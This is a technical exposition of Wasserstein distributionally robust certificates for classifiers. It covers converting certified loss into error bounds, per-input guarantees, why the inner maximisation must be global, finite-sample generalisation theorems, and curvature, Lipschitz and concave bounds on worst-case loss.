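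The conversion from radius to budget is easy to get wrong. Sinha and colleagues write the pointwise limit as $c\le\rho$, which for the squared cost means a distance of at most $\sqrt\rho$. For the loss $z^2$ and a radius of 2, the correct budget is 4 and the loss can reach 9. Someone who entered $\rho=2$ instead, and chose the best penalty for it, would report a bound of only 5.83.

For the logistic classifier from the earlier sections, the bound is loose for both adversaries. The classifier's weight norm is 2 and all the data lie at margin 3, where the ordinary loss is 0.049. At $\gamma=0.6$, the inner problem is strongly concave and the surrogate is 0.053, so the certificate for a radius of 0.5 is $0.053+0.6\times0.25=0.203$. The true worst-case loss is 0.142 under the distributional adversary and 0.127 under the pointwise one.

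A simpler certificate adds $\varepsilon$ times the steepest slope of the loss anywhere. Chu describes such bounds as valid but often conservative. In this example the bound is $0.049+0.5\times2=1.049$, about five times the dual certificate. The loss $z^2$ has no steepest slope on the whole line, so this method gives no finite bound for it.

### From certified loss to certified error

Users usually care more about the share of wrong answers than about cross-entropy. A classifier picks the label with the highest probability, so if it makes a mistake, some wrong label has at least as much probability as the correct one. The correct label then has probability at most $1/2$, and the cross-entropy is at least $\ln2\approx0.693$. *Mixture of Experts for Node Classification* (2024) uses this threshold for two classes, but the argument works for any number. An error therefore counts as at most $\ell/\ln2$,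 and averaging gives

$$\text{error under any attack within budget }\rho\ \le\ \frac{C_\gamma(\rho)}{\ln2}.$$

A certified loss of 0.10 caps the error at $0.10/0.693$, or about 14.4%.

Having more classes doesn't justify dividing the certified loss by a larger constant, because a misclassified input can still give its correct label a probability of almost 1/2. *BARACK* (2022), a paper on classifiers that have to work well across subgroups, divides by the logarithm of the number of classes $K$, on the grounds that this probability is at most $1/K$. This is wrong for more than two classes, since the $1/K$ threshold is only a minimum for the label that the classifier picks. With ten classes and probabilities of 0.51 for a wrong label and 0.49 for the correct one, the cross-entropy is 0.71, below $\ln10\approx2.30$. Dividing by $\ln10$ would turn a certified loss of 0.10 into an error cap of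 4.3%, which the certificate doesn't support.

The correct cap of 14.4% is attainable, but only if the classifier narrowly misclassifies 14.4% of the inputs and classifies the rest correctly with complete confidence. Real classifiers don't behave like this, and the cap is loose for two reasons.

The error cap can be loose because correct answers also have positive loss. A network that gives every correct label a probability of 0.9 makes no mistakes, but its average loss is 0.105 and its error cap is 15.2%. With ten classes, a network could give every correct label 0.4 and split the rest evenly among the other nine. It would still make no mistakes, but its loss would be 0.92 and its cap 132%. Once the certified loss reaches $\ln 2$, the cap is at least 100% and no longer limits the error.

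Second, one confident mistake can count as several errors. If the correct label has a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6, which the conversion counts as 6.6 errors. Because the adversary maximises loss, it will produce a few very confident mistakes rather than many narrow ones when the transport costs allow.

For the same reasons, certified losses can't reliably rank classifiers by error. *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks* (2018) points out that in ordinary training, cross-entropy bounds the error, but the network with the lower cross-entropy may not have the lower error. For example, with two classes, a network that gives the correct label probability 0.9 on every input has a loss of 0.105 and makes no errors. A network that gives the correct label probability 0.4 on 5% of the inputs and 0.99 on the rest has a lower loss, 0.055, but misclassifies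 5% of the inputs.

Noisy labels add further slack, because even the best possible classifier then has positive cross-entropy. *Classification Error Bound for Low Bayes Error Conditions in Machine Learning* (2025) derives a linear bound on error whose constant term depends on the entropy of the true distribution and the lowest achievable error. Certifying with this bound would require knowing or bounding both quantities.

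Changing the loss can help more. *BARACK* considers the squared loss $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. A mistake has $p\le1/2$, so its squared loss is at least $1/4$, and the error is at most four times the certified squared loss. For a network that always gives the correct label 0.9, the cap at zero budget falls from 15.2% to 4%. Even a very confident mistake counts as at most four mistakes in this bound. The user has to recompute the surrogates with the new loss, since a certificate for cross-entropy does not directly provide one for the squared loss.

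Certifying the error itself would avoid the conversion. For a correctly classified input, the surrogate would be $\max(0,1-\gamma r^2)$, where $r$ is the distance to the nearest misclassified point. However, the error is a step function with no useful gradient, so the inner search would need a separate method to bound $r$ from below.

### Average loss and individual inputs

A bound on average loss does not guarantee that any particular input keeps its label. On 1,000 test images with a certified loss of 0.10, up to 144 could be wrong after an attack, and the certificate doesn't identify which ones. If the set has ten equally common classes, the classifier could get every image of one class wrong without violating the bound.

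The difference between an average guarantee and a guarantee for each sample matters when the attacker has a specific target. *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023) points out that attackers may go after individual samples, while researchers usually judge certification methods by averages over many. For example, someone who wants one forged document to pass a check needs the classifier to be wrong only about that document, whatever its average loss on others.

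Most certified defences work input by input. Randomised smoothing, for example, classifies many noisy copies of an input and proves that the averaged prediction does not change within some distance of the input. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*, object that the certified prediction may be wrong, and that such certificates don't describe performance on the population of inputs. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) likewise calls the per-input certificate a local guarantee and finds that the literature often doesn't specify what it means globally.

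When labels are available, we can address the objection about wrong predictions by counting only inputs that are both correctly classified and certified. The fraction of such inputs is a lower bound on accuracy under the pointwise adversary, but it gives no direct bound under the distributional adversary, which can move some inputs much farther than $\varepsilon$.

The individual surrogates contain more information than their average, and they can certify single inputs too. The inequality at the start of the proof implies, for each data point separately,

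$$\max_{\|x-x_i\|_2\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;x,y_i)\le\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)+\gamma\varepsilon^2 .$$

If the right side is below $\ln2$, no perturbation within $\varepsilon$ can make the classifier misclassify this input. When the true label is unknown, the same calculation with the predicted label shows that the prediction cannot change. The share of inputs that fail this test is an upper bound on the error under the pointwise adversary. This share is at most $C_\gamma(\varepsilon^2)/\ln2$, because every failing input adds at least $\ln2$ to the sum being averaged.

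The difference can be large. For the logistic classifier at a radius of 0.5, dividing the certificate by $\ln2$ gives an error cap of 29%. But the right side is 0.203 for every input, well below $\ln2$, so the pointwise adversary cannot cause any errors. The same penalty certifies every input up to a radius of 1.03, although the decision boundary is 1.5 away. The distributional adversary with the equivalent budget of 0.25 can still cause errors. Moving mass across the boundary uses $1.5^2=2.25$ of the budget per unit of mass, so this adversary can push $0.25/2.25$, or about 11%, of the mass across.

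### Why the inner maximum must be global

Every guarantee above assumes that $\phi_\gamma$ is the true maximum of the inner problem. If the search stops at a lower value, the computed bound may not be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The perturbed points are still a valid attack, so their average loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss at the budget they use.

When the logistic classifier's penalty is lowered from 0.6 to 0.3, the inner problem's objective has two peaks. One is 0.26 from the data point and has height 0.060. The other is 3.23 away, across the decision boundary, and has height 0.361. Gradient ascent from the data point stops at the nearer, lower peak.

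| Radius $\varepsilon$ | True worst-case loss | Number from the local peak | Certificate from the global peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.142 | 0.135 | 0.436 |
| 1 | 0.392 | 0.360 | 0.661 |

Both numbers from the local peak are below the true worst-case loss, so neither is a valid certificate. The valid certificate at $\gamma=0.6$ was 0.203 for a radius of 0.5, so someone who tried both penalties and kept the lower result would discard the valid bound and report the false one. Choosing the lowest of several certificates is safe only if the search found the global maximum at each penalty.

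Strong concavity rules out a second peak, but the search can still stop before it reaches the maximum. In the earlier example with the loss $z^2$ and $\gamma=1.1$, the unfinished search gave a surrogate of about 8.7 instead of 11. At a budget of 100, the computed value is then 118.7, which is below the true worst-case loss of 121. If the inner objective is strongly concave with modulus $\lambda$ and has gradient $g$ at the stopping point, its value there is at most $\|g\|_2^2/(2\lambda)$ below the maximum. Adding this amount to each surrogate restores a valid bound, and in the example it adds exactly the missing 2.3. The correction needs a proven value of $\lambda$, which requires a valid smoothness constant $L$.

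ReLU networks generally have no finite smoothness constant $L$, so Yang and colleagues obtain one by adding Gaussian noise to the input and averaging the loss over the noise. If the loss lies between 0 and $M$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, the averaged loss has a smoothness constant of at most $2M/\sigma^2$. With the squared distance as the cost, this guarantees strong concavity for any penalty $\gamma$ above $M/\sigma^2$. But the certificate includes the term $\gamma\rho$, which exceeds $M$ at such penalties once $\rho$ reaches $\sigma^2$. Since the loss never exceeds $M$, the guarantee is useful only when $\rho < \sigma^2$, which means radii smaller than the standard deviation of the noise.

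Yang and colleagues also prove that, at a given budget, the worst-case loss of the smoothed classifier is no higher than that of the original. But their budget includes the transport cost of the noise, which leaves less for deliberate changes to the smoothed classifier's inputs. In $d$ dimensions the noise adds $d\sigma^2$ to the average squared distance, which is 7.84 for MNIST images and $\sigma=0.1$. Their training algorithm estimates the average over the noise from a limited number of samples and approximates the maximiser with gradient steps, so a certificate computed in the same way would have to allow for both errors.

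## Does the guarantee carry over from the sample to new data?

The certificate $C_\gamma(\rho)$ covers distributions near the $n$ data points used to compute it. An attacker on a deployed classifier perturbs new data from $P_0$, the distribution that produced those points, and the average surrogate may be higher under $P_0$ than on the sample. This is a particular concern when the same data were also used to train the weights, because training favours weights whose surrogates happen to be low on that sample.

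Sinha and colleagues bound the difference for losses that never exceed $M$ in size. By their first generalisation theorem, with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$ over the draw of the sample,

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]\ \le\ C_\gamma(\rho)+e_n(t)$$

for all weights $\theta$ and all budgets $\rho$ at once. The bound therefore applies to weights that came out of training on this very sample, and a user can pick the budget afterwards. For a fixed penalty, the standard argument gives the error term

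$$e_n(t)=\frac{b_1M}{\sqrt n}\int_0^1\sqrt{\log N(Mu)}\,du+b_2M\sqrt{\frac tn},$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are numerical constants and $N$ is a covering number, explained below. The second part allows for an unlucky sample, and $t=3$ gives 95% confidence. The first part is the price of choosing the weights from the data.

In the published error term, the first coefficient is $\gamma\sqrt M$ instead of the $M$ used here, and a corollary drops the $\gamma$. Neither published version scales correctly when the units of the loss change, so the theorem's rate is more reliable than its constants. The theorem is also stated for all penalties at once, but the proof covers only one penalty at a time. Someone who wants to choose among 20 penalties listed in advance can replace $t$ by $t+\log 20$, or about $t+3$.

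### Covering numbers

Each setting of the weights gives one loss function. The covering number $N(u)$ is the length of the shortest list of functions such that each of these loss functions is within $u$ of one function on the list at every input. For a single function, the sample average typically differs from the true average by an amount of order $M/\sqrt n$. For a list of $N$ functions, the largest difference is of order $M\sqrt{\log N/n}$. The integral combines the lists for different values of $u$.

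If two loss functions differ by at most $u$ everywhere, their surrogates also differ by at most $u$, because each surrogate subtracts the same transport penalty from its loss before taking the supremum. A list of functions that approximates every loss to within $u$ therefore gives an equally long list that does the same for the surrogates. The sampling error then has the same rate as in ordinary training, even though the adversary can choose from infinitely many distributions.

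Suppose there are $d$ weights, no two allowed settings are more than $D$ apart, and the loss changes by at most $k$ per unit change in the weights. Then

$$N(u)\le\Big(1+\frac{kD}{u}\Big)^d.$$

With $kD=1$ and $u=0.01$, this allows 101 functions for one weight and about $10^{20}$ for ten. The logarithm of this count grows in proportion to the number of weights $d$, so the error is of order $M\sqrt{d/n}$. Doubling $d$ requires twice as many examples for the same bound, and halving the error requires four times as many.

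These terms are large for deep networks. A network with a million weights, trained on the 60,000 training images of MNIST, has $\sqrt{d/n}\approx4$, so the bound would add about four times the highest possible loss, before counting the constants. Sinha and colleagues concede that the terms may be too large for security-critical applications, and they leave $e_n$ out when they plot their certificates. As an alternative, they certify only a given test set, which needs no sampling term.

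If the test set played no part in training, a simpler population guarantee holds, with no need for a covering number, because the weights are fixed before the test examples are seen. For a loss between 0 and $M$ and a penalty fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far an average of bounded quantities strays from its mean) gives an error term of $M\sqrt{t/(2n)}$. With 10,000 test images, $t=3$ and the squared loss $(1-p)^2$, for which $M=1$, the term is 0.012. Since the classification error is at most four times the certified squared loss, this adds about 4.9 percentage points to the upper bound on the classification error.

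### Achieved robustness on new data

The sample certificate is exact at the achieved robustness $\hat\rho_n$. The second generalisation theorem of Sinha and colleagues compares this number with its population value $\hat\rho$, the average transport cost when the adversary attacks $P_0$ at the same penalty. It assumes bounded inputs and an inner problem that is strongly concave with modulus $\lambda$. It also requires either the transport cost or the loss to change at a bounded rate as the perturbed point moves. In the first case, the proof gives

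$$\Pr\Big(\sup_\theta|\hat\rho_n(\theta)-\hat\rho(\theta)|\ge s\Big)\le 2\,N_\Theta\Big(\frac{\lambda s}{4k_ck_\theta}\Big)\,e^{-ns^2/(8R^2)}.$$

Here $R$ is the highest cost of a single move, $k_c$ bounds how fast the cost changes with the perturbed point, and $k_\theta$ bounds how fast the input gradient changes with the weights. $N_\Theta(r)$ is the number of weight settings needed so that every allowed setting is within $r$ of at least one of them. The second case works the same way.

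Strong concavity ensures that each maximiser moves at most $k_\theta/\lambda$ times the change in the weights. Nearby weights therefore produce nearly equal transport costs, so checking a finite set of weights is enough. The error is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, up to a logarithmic factor that grows as $\lambda$ approaches zero.

Without strong concavity, the achieved robustness can jump. For the two cats at $\gamma=1/49$, a slight shift of the decision boundary can raise the achieved robustness from about 0.5 to about 25, because moving the farther cat then increases the loss by more than the penalty.

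### A ball that contains the true distribution

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn instead chose a Wasserstein ball around the sample large enough to contain $P_0$ with high probability. When the ball contains $P_0$, the worst-case loss over the ball is at least the true loss for every classifier, with no error term. Adding $\varepsilon$ to the ball's radius also covers an attacker of radius $\varepsilon$.

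*Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) gives the required radius as order $n^{-1/\max(2,m)}$, where $m$ is the dimension of the data. The radius depends on $m$ because any coupling of $P_0$ with the sample must move all the mass of $P_0$ to sample points, which are sparse in high dimensions. Balls of radius $r$ around $n$ points fill a volume proportional to $nr^m$, so for data spread throughout the space, the typical distance to the nearest sample point is of order $n^{-1/m}$.

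For 784 pixels and 60,000 images, $n^{-1/m}$ is 0.986. With a hundred times as many images it is 0.980, and halving it would take $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$, times as many. (Real images occupy only a small part of pixel space, so the distance may well shrink faster than this, but the general theorem doesn't take advantage of that.)

This route fails when changing a label has infinite cost. If the population is half cats and half dogs but the sample has 51 cats and 49 dogs, the transport cost between the two distributions is infinite and exceeds any finite budget. The theorem of Sinha and colleagues avoids the problem because it compares averages of surrogates and doesn't use the distance between the sample and $P_0$.

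### Why a smaller ball is enough

For each classifier, the ball only has to contain some distribution on which the loss is at least as high as on $P_0$, which need not be $P_0$ itself. Take linear losses $w\cdot z$ in $m$ dimensions, where every coordinate has standard deviation $\sigma$. The sample mean typically differs from the true mean by about $\sigma\sqrt{m/n}$, so the sample underestimates the loss by at most $\|w\|_2$ times that distance. The worst-case loss over a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ exceeds the sample loss by $\|w\|_2\varepsilon$. A radius of about $\sigma\sqrt{m/n}$ therefore covers the typical sampling error for every $w$ at once. With the MNIST figures this radius is $0.114\sigma$, and quadrupling the data halves it.

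Extending this to general losses took several steps. Lee and Raginsky (2017), in *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances*, keep the radius $\varepsilon$ fixed and compare the classifier trained on the sample with the best one for the population's worst case. If no loss has a slope above $k$, the difference shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. But for the Wasserstein distance of order 2, one term in the bound is $48k\,\mathrm{diam}^2/(\varepsilon\sqrt n)$, where diam is the largest distance between two data points, and this term grows without limit as the radius shrinks. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) reports that Lee and Raginsky's first bound had the same defect and that they added the slope assumption to remove it. The assumption removes the defect at order 1 but not at order 2.

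Lee and Raginsky also show that, at order 2, the best penalty for their trained classifier is at most $k/\varepsilon$. To approximate training with a prescribed radius, they suggest running fixed-penalty training, as in WRM, over a fine grid of penalties between 0 and this bound. For a linear loss, the best penalty is half this bound.

Gao instead lets the radius shrink at about $1/\sqrt n$ and shows that the true loss exceeds the sample's worst-case loss by at most a term of order $1/n$. *Generalization Bounds for (Wasserstein) Robust Optimization*, by An and Gao, covers more losses, including some with kinks. Both works use transportation-information inequalities, conditions that bound the transport distance between the data distribution and another distribution using an information measure of how much they differ. According to *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein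 Distributionally Robust Models* by Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), the leftover terms in both works vanish only if the radius goes to zero. A shrinking radius is suitable for preventing overfitting but not for defending against an attacker of fixed strength.

### Paying for sampling error out of the budget

Azizian and colleagues get rid of the leftover term by giving up some of the budget. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* sets out the mechanism for a wider class of losses. Suppose that, for every penalty that matters, the sample average of the surrogates is at most $\gamma a_n$ below the population average. Then

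$$\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)\ \ge\ \gamma(\rho-a_n)+\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]\ \ge\ \sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho-a_n}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)].$$

Minimising the left side over $\gamma$ gives the sample's worst-case loss at budget $\rho$, so this loss is at least the population's worst-case loss at the smaller budget $\rho-a_n$.

Small penalties are a problem because a given sampling error then uses up a large amount of the budget. The proof therefore requires a positive lower bound on the best penalty, so the budget must stay below the level at which that penalty reaches zero. This critical budget is the average transport cost of moving all the mass to the highest points of the loss, for the classifier where that average is lowest.

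| Result | Assumptions | Radius or budget | Error term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Raginsky | bounded inputs; bounded losses with bounded slope | any fixed radius | order $1/\sqrt n$, but grows at order 2 as the radius shrinks |
| Gao | a condition on the data distribution; at order 2, also a smooth loss | radius of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithms | order $1/n$, up to logarithms |
| An and Gao | a condition on the data distribution; losses with bounded slope or piecewise smooth | shrinking radius | vanishes with the radius |
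| Azizian and colleagues | compact convex data space; squared Euclidean cost; twice differentiable losses; mean squared gradient norm bounded away from zero | radius at least of order $1/\sqrt n$, below a critical value | none |
| *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* | compact data space; continuous cost and losses, including ReLU networks; finite covering-number integral; positive critical budget | budget at least of order $1/\sqrt n$ | none |

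The last two rates are not directly comparable, because one is for a radius and the other is for a budget. With the squared Euclidean cost, a budget of order $1/\sqrt n$ is a radius of order $n^{-1/4}$. Halving the radius therefore takes 16 times as much data under the result that covers the wider class of losses, instead of four times as much.

The result of Azizian and colleagues also holds when an attacker perturbs new data. The sample's worst-case loss at radius $\varepsilon$ bounds the loss under every distribution whose squared order-2 distance from $P_0$ is at most $\varepsilon(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_n)$, where $\varepsilon_n$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$. If $\varepsilon_n$ were 0.1, protection at radius 0.5 would require certifying the sample at a radius of about 0.553.

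Two of the assumptions are awkward for classifiers. Neither result allows an infinite cost for changing labels. Both results also exclude any network whose loss is the same at every input. This includes a network whose output weights are all zero, because it gives every class the same probability. The set of allowed weights has to stay away from such networks.

The constants are also very large. In the more general theorem, if losses are at most 1, the covering-number integral and the lower limit on the penalty both equal 1, and the confidence level is 95%, then the minimum budget is about $293/\sqrt n$, or 1.2 for 60,000 examples. The theorem then applies only if $n$ exceeds about 2.6 million divided by the square of the critical budget. The covering-number integral grows as the square root of the number of weights, so the result would be much worse for a deep network. These theorems remove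 the dimension from the exponent, but a user who needs a number for a trained network will get a better one from a held-out test set.

### Fixed budgets and reweighted data

Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, return to a fixed budget, which they consider the right setting for adversarial training. They allow transport costs that charge nothing for moves up to some distance and a rising price beyond it, and they keep the infinite cost for changing labels. They assume a convex set of inputs and a bounded loss with bounded slope in the input. If the loss lies between 0 and $M$, the probability that the best achievable worst-case loss on the population exceeds its sample counterpart by $2D_n+s$ or more is at most

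$$e^{-2ns^2/M^2}.$$

The same bound holds in the other direction. $D_n$ measures the complexity of the class of losses and goes to zero under suitable conditions. This inequality compares optimal values, and a companion theorem shows that the best classifier for the sample is nearly the best for the population. Training a deep network may not find either optimum, but Sinha and colleagues' theorem applies to whatever weights training returns.

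Birrell and Shen also give the first such guarantees for optimal-transport-regularised divergences. Here the adversary first reweights the data points, with a penalty set by an information measure such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and then moves them at the usual transport cost. For example, it could give the cat at 9 more weight before moving it across the boundary.

Reweighting can change the shares of the classes, so a class that is rare in the sample makes the estimate unreliable. The result covers only classification, and its failure probability includes an extra term $e^{-2n(p_y-p_0)^2}$ for each class with true share $p_y$, where $p_0$ is a constant below every true share. With ten equally common classes and $p_0=0.05$, these terms add up to about 0.07 for $n=1{,}000$ examples and are negligible for $n=10{,}000$.

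### Separate allowances for sampling error and attack

It is hard to choose one radius to cover both sampling error and attacks, because only sampling error shrinks with more data. In *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*, Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024) use a separate radius for each. Their adversary first picks a distribution within an order-1 Wasserstein ball around the sample, which allows for sampling error, and then moves each input by at most a fixed attack radius $r$. They do this because adversarially trained models tend to overfit more than ordinary ones.

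For logistic regression, an attack of radius $r$ lowers every margin $m_i$ by $r\|w\|_2$. The attacked loss has the same maximum slope as the ordinary one, so the earlier argument for logistic regression still works. If labels cannot change, the worst case with sampling radius $\varepsilon$ is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\big(1+e^{-m_i+r\|w\|_2}\big)+\varepsilon\|w\|_2 .$$

For the logistic classifier from the earlier sections, an attack radius of 0.5 gives 0.127, and a sampling radius of 0.1 adds 0.2. Selvi and colleagues let labels change at a finite cost and get a convex program instead of this formula.

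The sampling allowance is the larger part here, and a second data set may help reduce it. Suppose this data set, perhaps synthetic or from another region, has a source within a known or estimated Wasserstein distance of $P_0$. A ball around the second data set, with a radius that covers both this distance and the set's own sampling error, also contains $P_0$ with high probability. The adversary can then be restricted to distributions in both balls. If each ball contains $P_0$ with probability 97.5%, their intersection contains it with probability at least 95%.

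Optimising over the intersection is NP-hard for the logistic loss, even without an attack, so Selvi and colleagues solve a convex relaxation. The relaxation outperformed their benchmark methods on standard data sets. They mostly set the radii by cross-validation, which picks radii that give good predictions on held-out data. These radii may be too small for the balls to contain $P_0$.

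## Is the certificate valid and tight for real neural networks?

The certificate $C_\gamma(\rho)$ is a valid bound only if the inner search finds the true maximum at every data point. This is easy to confirm for a classifier with one input and a simple formula for its loss. The evidence for a network with hundreds of inputs is partly empirical and supports some of the necessary conditions much better than others.

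### The original plots

Sinha and colleagues plotted their certificate for two networks with ELU activations. The first classifies points in the plane as inside or outside a circle, using data that excludes the points nearest the circle. At its training penalty of 2, the inner problem was strongly concave over the training data. The second is a convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters across the whole image) for MNIST, trained with a penalty of about 0.37.

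For each network, they compared the certificate with the worst-case loss on the test set, which they estimated by attacking the network. They fixed a penalty, searched for the worst perturbation of each test point, and recorded the average loss and average transport cost. Repeating this with other penalties traced a curve of loss against transport cost. The certificate lay above the curve and was almost tight near the achieved robustness.

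The plots omit the statistical error term, so the comparison is good evidence that the certificate holds on test data in practice, even without that term.

Comparing the certificate with the estimated worst case gives much weaker evidence that the certificate is valid, because both curves come from the same kind of gradient search. If the search misses a high peak, both curves come out too low, and the certificate can still lie above the estimated worst case.

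The curvature of the inner problem is the better evidence for validity. At the main MNIST penalty, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training data. If the computed surrogates for the other 2%, about 1,200 images, were too low by 5 on average, the certificate would be too low by 0.1, and the error cap derived from it would be too low by 14 percentage points. At a penalty of about 0.18, which allows a larger budget, strong concavity failed for over 10% of the data, or more than 6,000 images.

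### Checking curvature at the data points

Even the 98% figure is weaker evidence than it seems if it comes from the approximate check that Sinha and colleagues suggest, which uses second derivatives at the training points. The inner objective can curve downwards at a data point and upwards a short distance away.

This happens for the logistic classifier from the earlier sections, with weight norm 2 and all the data at margin 3. The upward curvature of its loss at the data is 0.18. At a penalty of 0.3, the squared transport cost subtracts 0.6 from this, so the inner problem passes the check. But the loss curves upwards by more than 0.6 at distances between about 0.75 and 2.25 from the data, around the decision boundary. The higher peak that gradient ascent missed in the earlier example lies beyond this region. The check passes at any penalty above 0.09, but the inner problem is strongly concave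 everywhere only when the penalty is above 0.5.

Checking again at the point where the search stops can't show that it found the highest peak, because the curvature there is consistent with a maximum either way. A proof has to cover every place where a higher peak could be. The maximiser's gain in loss must be at least its penalised transport cost, so if the loss lies between 0 and $M$, the maximiser is at most $\sqrt{M/\gamma}$ from the data point. For the MNIST penalty of 0.37 and a maximum loss of, say, 5, this distance is 3.7. The average image has length 9.21, so this is a large region in 784 dimensions, and no practical number of spot checks could cover it.

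### Global curvature bounds

A bound on the curvature that holds for every input would close this gap. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) derives such bounds for networks with differentiable activations and uses them to certify individual inputs, with the same Lagrangian idea as in WRM.

Logits are a network's raw outputs, before their conversion into probabilities. Let $f(x)$ be the logit of the correct label minus the logit of some other label. The decision boundary between the two labels is the set where $f(x)=0$. If $r$ is the distance from an input $x_0$ to this boundary, then for every multiplier $\eta$

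$$\tfrac12 r^2\ \ge\ \min_x\Big\{\tfrac12\|x-x_0\|_2^2+\eta f(x)\Big\}.$$

This holds because $f$ is zero at the nearest boundary point, so the expression on the right equals $\frac12r^2$ there and its minimum can't be higher. Every multiplier therefore gives a lower bound on the distance, provided that the minimisation finds the global minimum.

The curvature bound guarantees this. Suppose $f$ never curves downwards at a rate above $|m|$. The squared distance contributes an upward curvature of 1, so the expression in braces is convex for any $\eta$ between 0 and $1/|m|$. This is WRM's condition in a different form. Minimising the expression is the same as maximising the loss $-f$ with a penalty of $1/(2\eta)$ on the squared distance, and the limit on $\eta$ means that this penalty must be at least $|m|/2$.

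If the minimiser for the best allowed $\eta$ lies on the boundary, the bound is exact, and the minimiser is provably the closest adversarial example for that label. For example, when $f(x)=3-2x-x^2$ and $x_0=0$, the nearest boundary point is $x=1$ and the true curvature bound is $|m|=2$. The multiplier $\eta=1/4$ is allowed and gives a certified distance of 1. If the only available curvature bound were $|m|=8$, the largest allowed multiplier would be $1/8$, and the certified distance would fall to 0.82. The certificate remains valid when the curvature is overestimated, but it becomes looser.

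For a network with one hidden layer, the matrix of second derivatives is

$$W_1^\top\,\mathrm{diag}\big(v\odot a''(W_1x+b)\big)\,W_1,$$

where $W_1$ and $b$ are the hidden layer's weights and biases, $v$ is the difference between the two labels' output weights, $a''$ is the second derivative of the activation, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The input appears only inside $a''$. For the hyperbolic tangent, $a''$ always lies between about $-0.77$ and $0.77$. Replacing each entry by its worst value gives two fixed matrices, whose extreme eigenvalues bound the curvature at every input. In deeper networks, every hidden layer adds a term that also involves the slopes of the layers before and after it. The bounds can therefore become very large unless training controls them, so Singla and Feizi add the curvature bound to the training loss as a regulariser.

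On MNIST, their networks with two, three and four layers reached certified accuracies of 69.8%, 57.8% and 53.2%. Training based on interval bound propagation, which passes lower and upper limits on each unit's value through the network, reached about 45% at all three depths. These accuracies depend on the perturbation radius, so the comparison between methods is more informative than any single figure. The method also found provably closest adversarial examples for 44%, 23% and 20% of inputs on networks of these depths. The decline with depth is consistent with the curvature bounds getting looser as layers are added.

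These bounds are for logits, whereas WRM needs one for the loss. With two classes the loss is $\log(1+e^{-f})$, and its second derivatives are

$$s(f)\,s(-f)\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top-s(-f)\,\nabla^2f,\qquad s(u)=\frac1{1+e^{-u}}.$$

If the gradient of $f$ has length at most $K$ everywhere, the upward curvature of the loss is at most $K^2/4+|m|$. Any penalty above half this bound makes the WRM certificate provable, apart from the small correction for an unfinished search. For the logistic classifier, $K=2$ and $m=0$, so the threshold is $1/2$.

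For a two-class network at a penalty of 0.37, this repair would require a small $K$, below about 1.7. More generally, the inner search moves an input by at most $K/(2\gamma)$, which is less than $4/K$ at any penalty that passes the test. If the best provable slope bound for a deep network were 100, the search would move an input by less than 0.04. The certificate would still be valid at larger budgets, but the term $\gamma\rho$ would make it useless. At a radius of 0.1, for example, $\gamma\rho$ would be at least 12.5.

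### A bound from the slope alone

The Lipschitz bound avoids the inner search entirely. A function is Lipschitz with constant $k$ if moving its input by a distance $t$ changes its value by at most $kt$. Suppose this holds for the loss, and take any distribution $P$ whose Wasserstein distance of order $p$ from the data distribution $P_0$ is at most $\varepsilon$. With an optimal coupling $M$ of the two,

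$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_M[\ell(Z)-\ell(Z_0)]\le k\,\mathbb{E}_M[d(Z,Z_0)]\le k\varepsilon .$$

The last step holds for every order $p$ because the average distance is at most the $p$-th root of the average $p$-th power of the distance. The bound doesn't require second derivatives, so it also applies to ReLU networks.

With the squared cost, exact surrogates and the best penalty, the WRM certificate is never looser than the Lipschitz bound, because moving a point raises the loss by no more than it would raise a linear loss with slope $k$, whose worst-case increase is also $k\varepsilon$. The Lipschitz bound is useful when exact surrogates can't be computed.

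A good $k$ is hard to find for a deep network. The usual method multiplies the layers' largest stretching factors, as if every layer stretched the same direction most, and the resulting overestimates multiply with depth. Suppose the first of two linear layers multiplies its two coordinates by 3 and $1/3$, and the second multiplies them by $1/3$ and 3. Together they leave every input unchanged, but the product of their largest stretching factors is 9.

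### The concave certificate

A single slope can also make the bound loose, because $k\varepsilon$ keeps growing even when the loss rises steeply at first and then levels off. Chu's concave certificate replaces the straight line with a concave curve.

Write $\Delta_i(t)$ for the growth curve of the data point $z_i$, the most that the loss can rise within distance $t$ of it. At order $p$, let $H$ be the least concave majorant, the smallest concave function with $H(t^p)\ge\Delta_i(t)$ for all $i$ and $t$. Then, for a coupling $M$ within the budget,

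$$\mathbb{E}_M[\ell(Z)-\ell(Z_0)]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_M\big[H(d(Z,Z_0)^p)\big]\ \le\ H\big(\mathbb{E}_M[d(Z,Z_0)^p]\big)\ \le\ H(\varepsilon^p).$$

The first step uses the definition of $H$. The second is Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average. The third holds because $H$ never decreases.

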